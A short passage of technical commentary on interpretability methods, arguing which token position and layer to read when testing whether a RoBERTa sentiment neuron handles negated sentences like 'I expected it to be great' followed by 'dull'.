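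The activation should come from a position where the model has processed the whole sentence. Ma and colleagues used the highest activation anywhere in the text, which would be misleading here. In a model that processes text from left to right, a contextual sentiment neuron might activate strongly at "great" in "I expected it to be great" and fall only at "dull", so its highest activation would be similar for both sentences. The layer also matters. *How Language Models Process Negation* finds that attention carries "not" to the negated word in early and middle layers, so this information may not yet have reached a neuron in an early layer.

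For RoBERTa's sentiment neuron, the natural position is the soft prompt where the neuron predicts the label best. Wang and colleagues could have run this test with a few hundred sentences and no word lists.
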